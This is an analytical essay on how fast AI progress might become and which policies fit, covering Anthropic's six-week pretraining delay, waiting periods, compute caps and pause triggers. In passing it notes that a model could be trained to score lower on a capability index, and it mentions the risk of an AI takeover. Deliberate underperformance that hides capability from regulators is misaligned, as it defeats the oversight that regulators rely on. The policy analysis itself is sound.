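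This is a good argument for urgency, but the claim that speed doesn't change the outcome is too strong unless people would waste any extra time. A slow takeoff would give researchers more weak systems to learn from and governments more chances to stop development. Ord lists several ways speed itself adds danger. Capabilities could advance faster than safety research and public understanding, and larger jumps between models would leave no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful ones do. The leader would also pull further ahead, because if two companies both move ten times as fast, a six-month gap between them equals five years of progress at the old pace.

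MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even if AI shared our goals, people would still face decisions about new weapons, extreme concentrations of power, the rights of digital beings and claims to resources in space. They accept that people could leave some of these problems to a trustworthy superintelligence. But others will arrive before it does, or have solutions that take time to put in place or that people would agree to only in advance. For example, rivals may be willing to share power while nobody knows who will end up with it, but much less willing once somebody has won.

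They suggest six preparations for today:

- Spread data centres and chip supply chains across democratic countries, so that no small group can monopolise advanced AI.
- Make it more likely that the politicians and executives in charge are responsible and competent.
- Build AI tools that help groups reason, negotiate and decide.
- Remove rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI.
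- Begin designing institutions for digital beings and for property in space.
- Help people understand an intelligence explosion before they have to make decisions during one.

Better tools for decision-making would be worth having even if takeoff lasted thirty years, so they are a safe choice when the speed is unknown. Rules for property in space are a riskier choice. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably object to the whole list, because most of it is preparation for a world in which people have survived building superintelligence.

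Smith has come to doubt that the intelligence explosion is the right thing to argue about. Almost every AI safety discussion Smith hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. One reason to share this doubt is that a model able to break into a hospital's computers is dangerous however slowly its developers built it. A government that watched only for an explosion could miss a disaster caused by an AI that never improved itself.

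But speed determines how much time the hospital has. It can replace its old software if such models appear three years after the first warnings, but probably not if they appear after three months. Many precautions make sense whether or not Smith is right. A company should protect its models from thieves whether it expects an explosion next year or only criminals with better tools.

### How quickly institutions respond

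In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. Some new rules, however, set short deadlines. From January 2027, New York will require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

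If AI were progressing ten times as fast as it used to, a company could make what used to be a month of progress in 72 hours, and five months of progress in 15 days. METR's study of Anthropic took about twelve weeks from first access to publication, which would be enough time for more than two years of progress at the old pace.

A takeoff might also be far advanced before it caused any reportable incident, because research can speed up without anything going visibly wrong. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's legislative proposals, supports state laws that make companies describe their safety practices, but argues that AI is now moving too fast for transparency to be enough.

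Courts are even slower. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that AI companies should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, and that liability can't ensure safety by itself. The prospect of a lawsuit may make a company more careful, but a case can take years. In a fast takeoff, the verdict would come long after anyone could correct the mistake.

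AI companies can change their own plans faster than governments can act. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development would be infeasible and undesirable, but that companies need to slow down enough to get through this period safely. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable.

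Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time these measures would gain. Lifland also considers a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter measure that would require companies to move most of their computing from making AI more capable to other uses, such as safety research and serving customers.

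| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
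| 15 percent cap on computing for capabilities, from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because Anthropic's researchers keep working during it, and the later training run can use whatever they discover. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. All the figures come from the AI Futures Project, which had badly underestimated the acceleration at Anthropic only months before, so the ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

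Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate of 2 to 3 days, since a delay can use up much of a company's commercial lead but hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. The estimate also leaves out any benefit from the security and alignment work, which Anthropic mainly delayed in order to finish before the new model existed.

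Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Outsiders could check more reliably if independent evaluators had roughly the same access as employees, as Amodei proposes.

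### Rules that respond to speed

Since nobody knows how fast takeoff will be, rules that do little if progress is slow and tighten if it speeds up would be useful. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to restrain AI development from the ability to evaluate its risks. Most rules that respond to speed need both, because a government can't slow AI down at the right moment if it can't tell how fast AI is progressing.

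Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on verifiable rewards. If a company's generation time fell from six months to four and then to two, regulators would see the cycle speeding up even if benchmark scores were too noisy to show any acceleration.

The figures could easily mislead, though. Improvement loops differ enormously in length, and many have no clear boundary between generations, so a company could truthfully report whichever loop looked least alarming. Generations can also get shorter because each one achieves less. If companies reported every quarter and took a month to prepare each report, some of the information would be four months old when it arrived, and a company with a generation time of one month would be four generations further on.

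A compulsory waiting period avoids some of these problems, because it slows faster loops proportionally more and nobody has to measure their speed. For example, five rounds of improvement might take 120, 60, 30, 15 and 7.5 days, or about 233 days in all. A 14-day wait after each round lengthens the first by only 12 percent but makes the last nearly three times as long, and the total rises to about 303 days. A 60-day wait makes the last round nine times as long and raises the total to about 533 days. The real delays would be shorter, since the company could keep using its older models for research while it waited.

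Amodei's proposal is weakest in how it decides which models have to wait. It covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release twenty improvements, each too small to count as significant, and use each one at once. Lifland's estimate for the 60- to 90-day wait generously assumes that the rule applies to every improvement. Amodei would also let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially, but if progress were faster than expected, this would help only if the agency decided quickly.

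Ord also mentions limits on how much capability may increase per month. Anthropic's own index has lately been rising by about 29 points a year, so a limit of 2.5 points a month would allow the present pace but nothing much faster. So small a change is hard to measure. If each model's score could be off by 3 points, the difference between two scores could be off by more than 4, which exceeds the monthly limit. Models also improve in jumps, so regulators would have to average over several months and would notice an acceleration late.

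A company could also train a model to do worse on the index, or make it better at something the index doesn't cover, such as designing experiments. And the company learns how capable a model is only after training it. At that point a regulator could forbid the company to use the model, but someone could still steal it.

Larsen and Dean propose limiting computing power, which avoids the need to measure capability. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing, and independent auditors would check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing to make AI more capable, and the rule cuts this to 19 percent. Computing is much easier to measure than intelligence, but companies would have an incentive to label research as something else. The same amount of computing also achieves more as algorithms improve, so a fixed cap would gradually become looser.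 Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

Pauses triggered by measurements are the most direct way to respond to speed, but Anthropic's policy shows how hard it is to choose a trigger that leaves enough time to stop without causing false alarms. Suppose a company has to stop when its progress reaches twice the normal pace, but needs three months to measure the pace, agree on the result and halt its work. If the pace is doubling every two months, it will be 5.7 times normal by the time work stops. To stop at four times normal, the company would have to set the trigger at 1.4 times. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic, so a trigger of 1.4 could easily go off when nothing unusual was happening.

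Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes a similar objection to pauses triggered by judgements of safety. Under such a rule, a company would have to convince independent auditors that a model was safe before deploying it, and halt development if it could not. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, even in theory, and the pressure to continue would be intense. Westover expects that companies would go on much as before, but with official approval.

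The burden of proof could make a large difference to how well companies measure their speed. A company that is allowed to continue until someone shows it is moving too fast benefits from vague measurements. If it must instead stop unless it can show that it is below the limit, it has a reason to measure well and publish the results. The second rule would cause more unnecessary pauses, and a company that expected them might resist it for that reason alone.

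Any of these rules could also fail if another country ignored it. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a one-year delay in the United States alone could erase the lead. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. That would make the lead last longer, but nobody has measured by how much.

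Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, trying very hard to negotiate, and resuming as slowly as the competition allows if the talks fail. This plan at least has a fallback, unlike those Mowshowitz criticises, but it depends on Chinese leaders seeing an American pause as a sign of seriousness rather than a chance to catch up. An agreement based on measured speed would be even harder to reach, because each country would have to trust figures that AI companies now treat as trade secrets.
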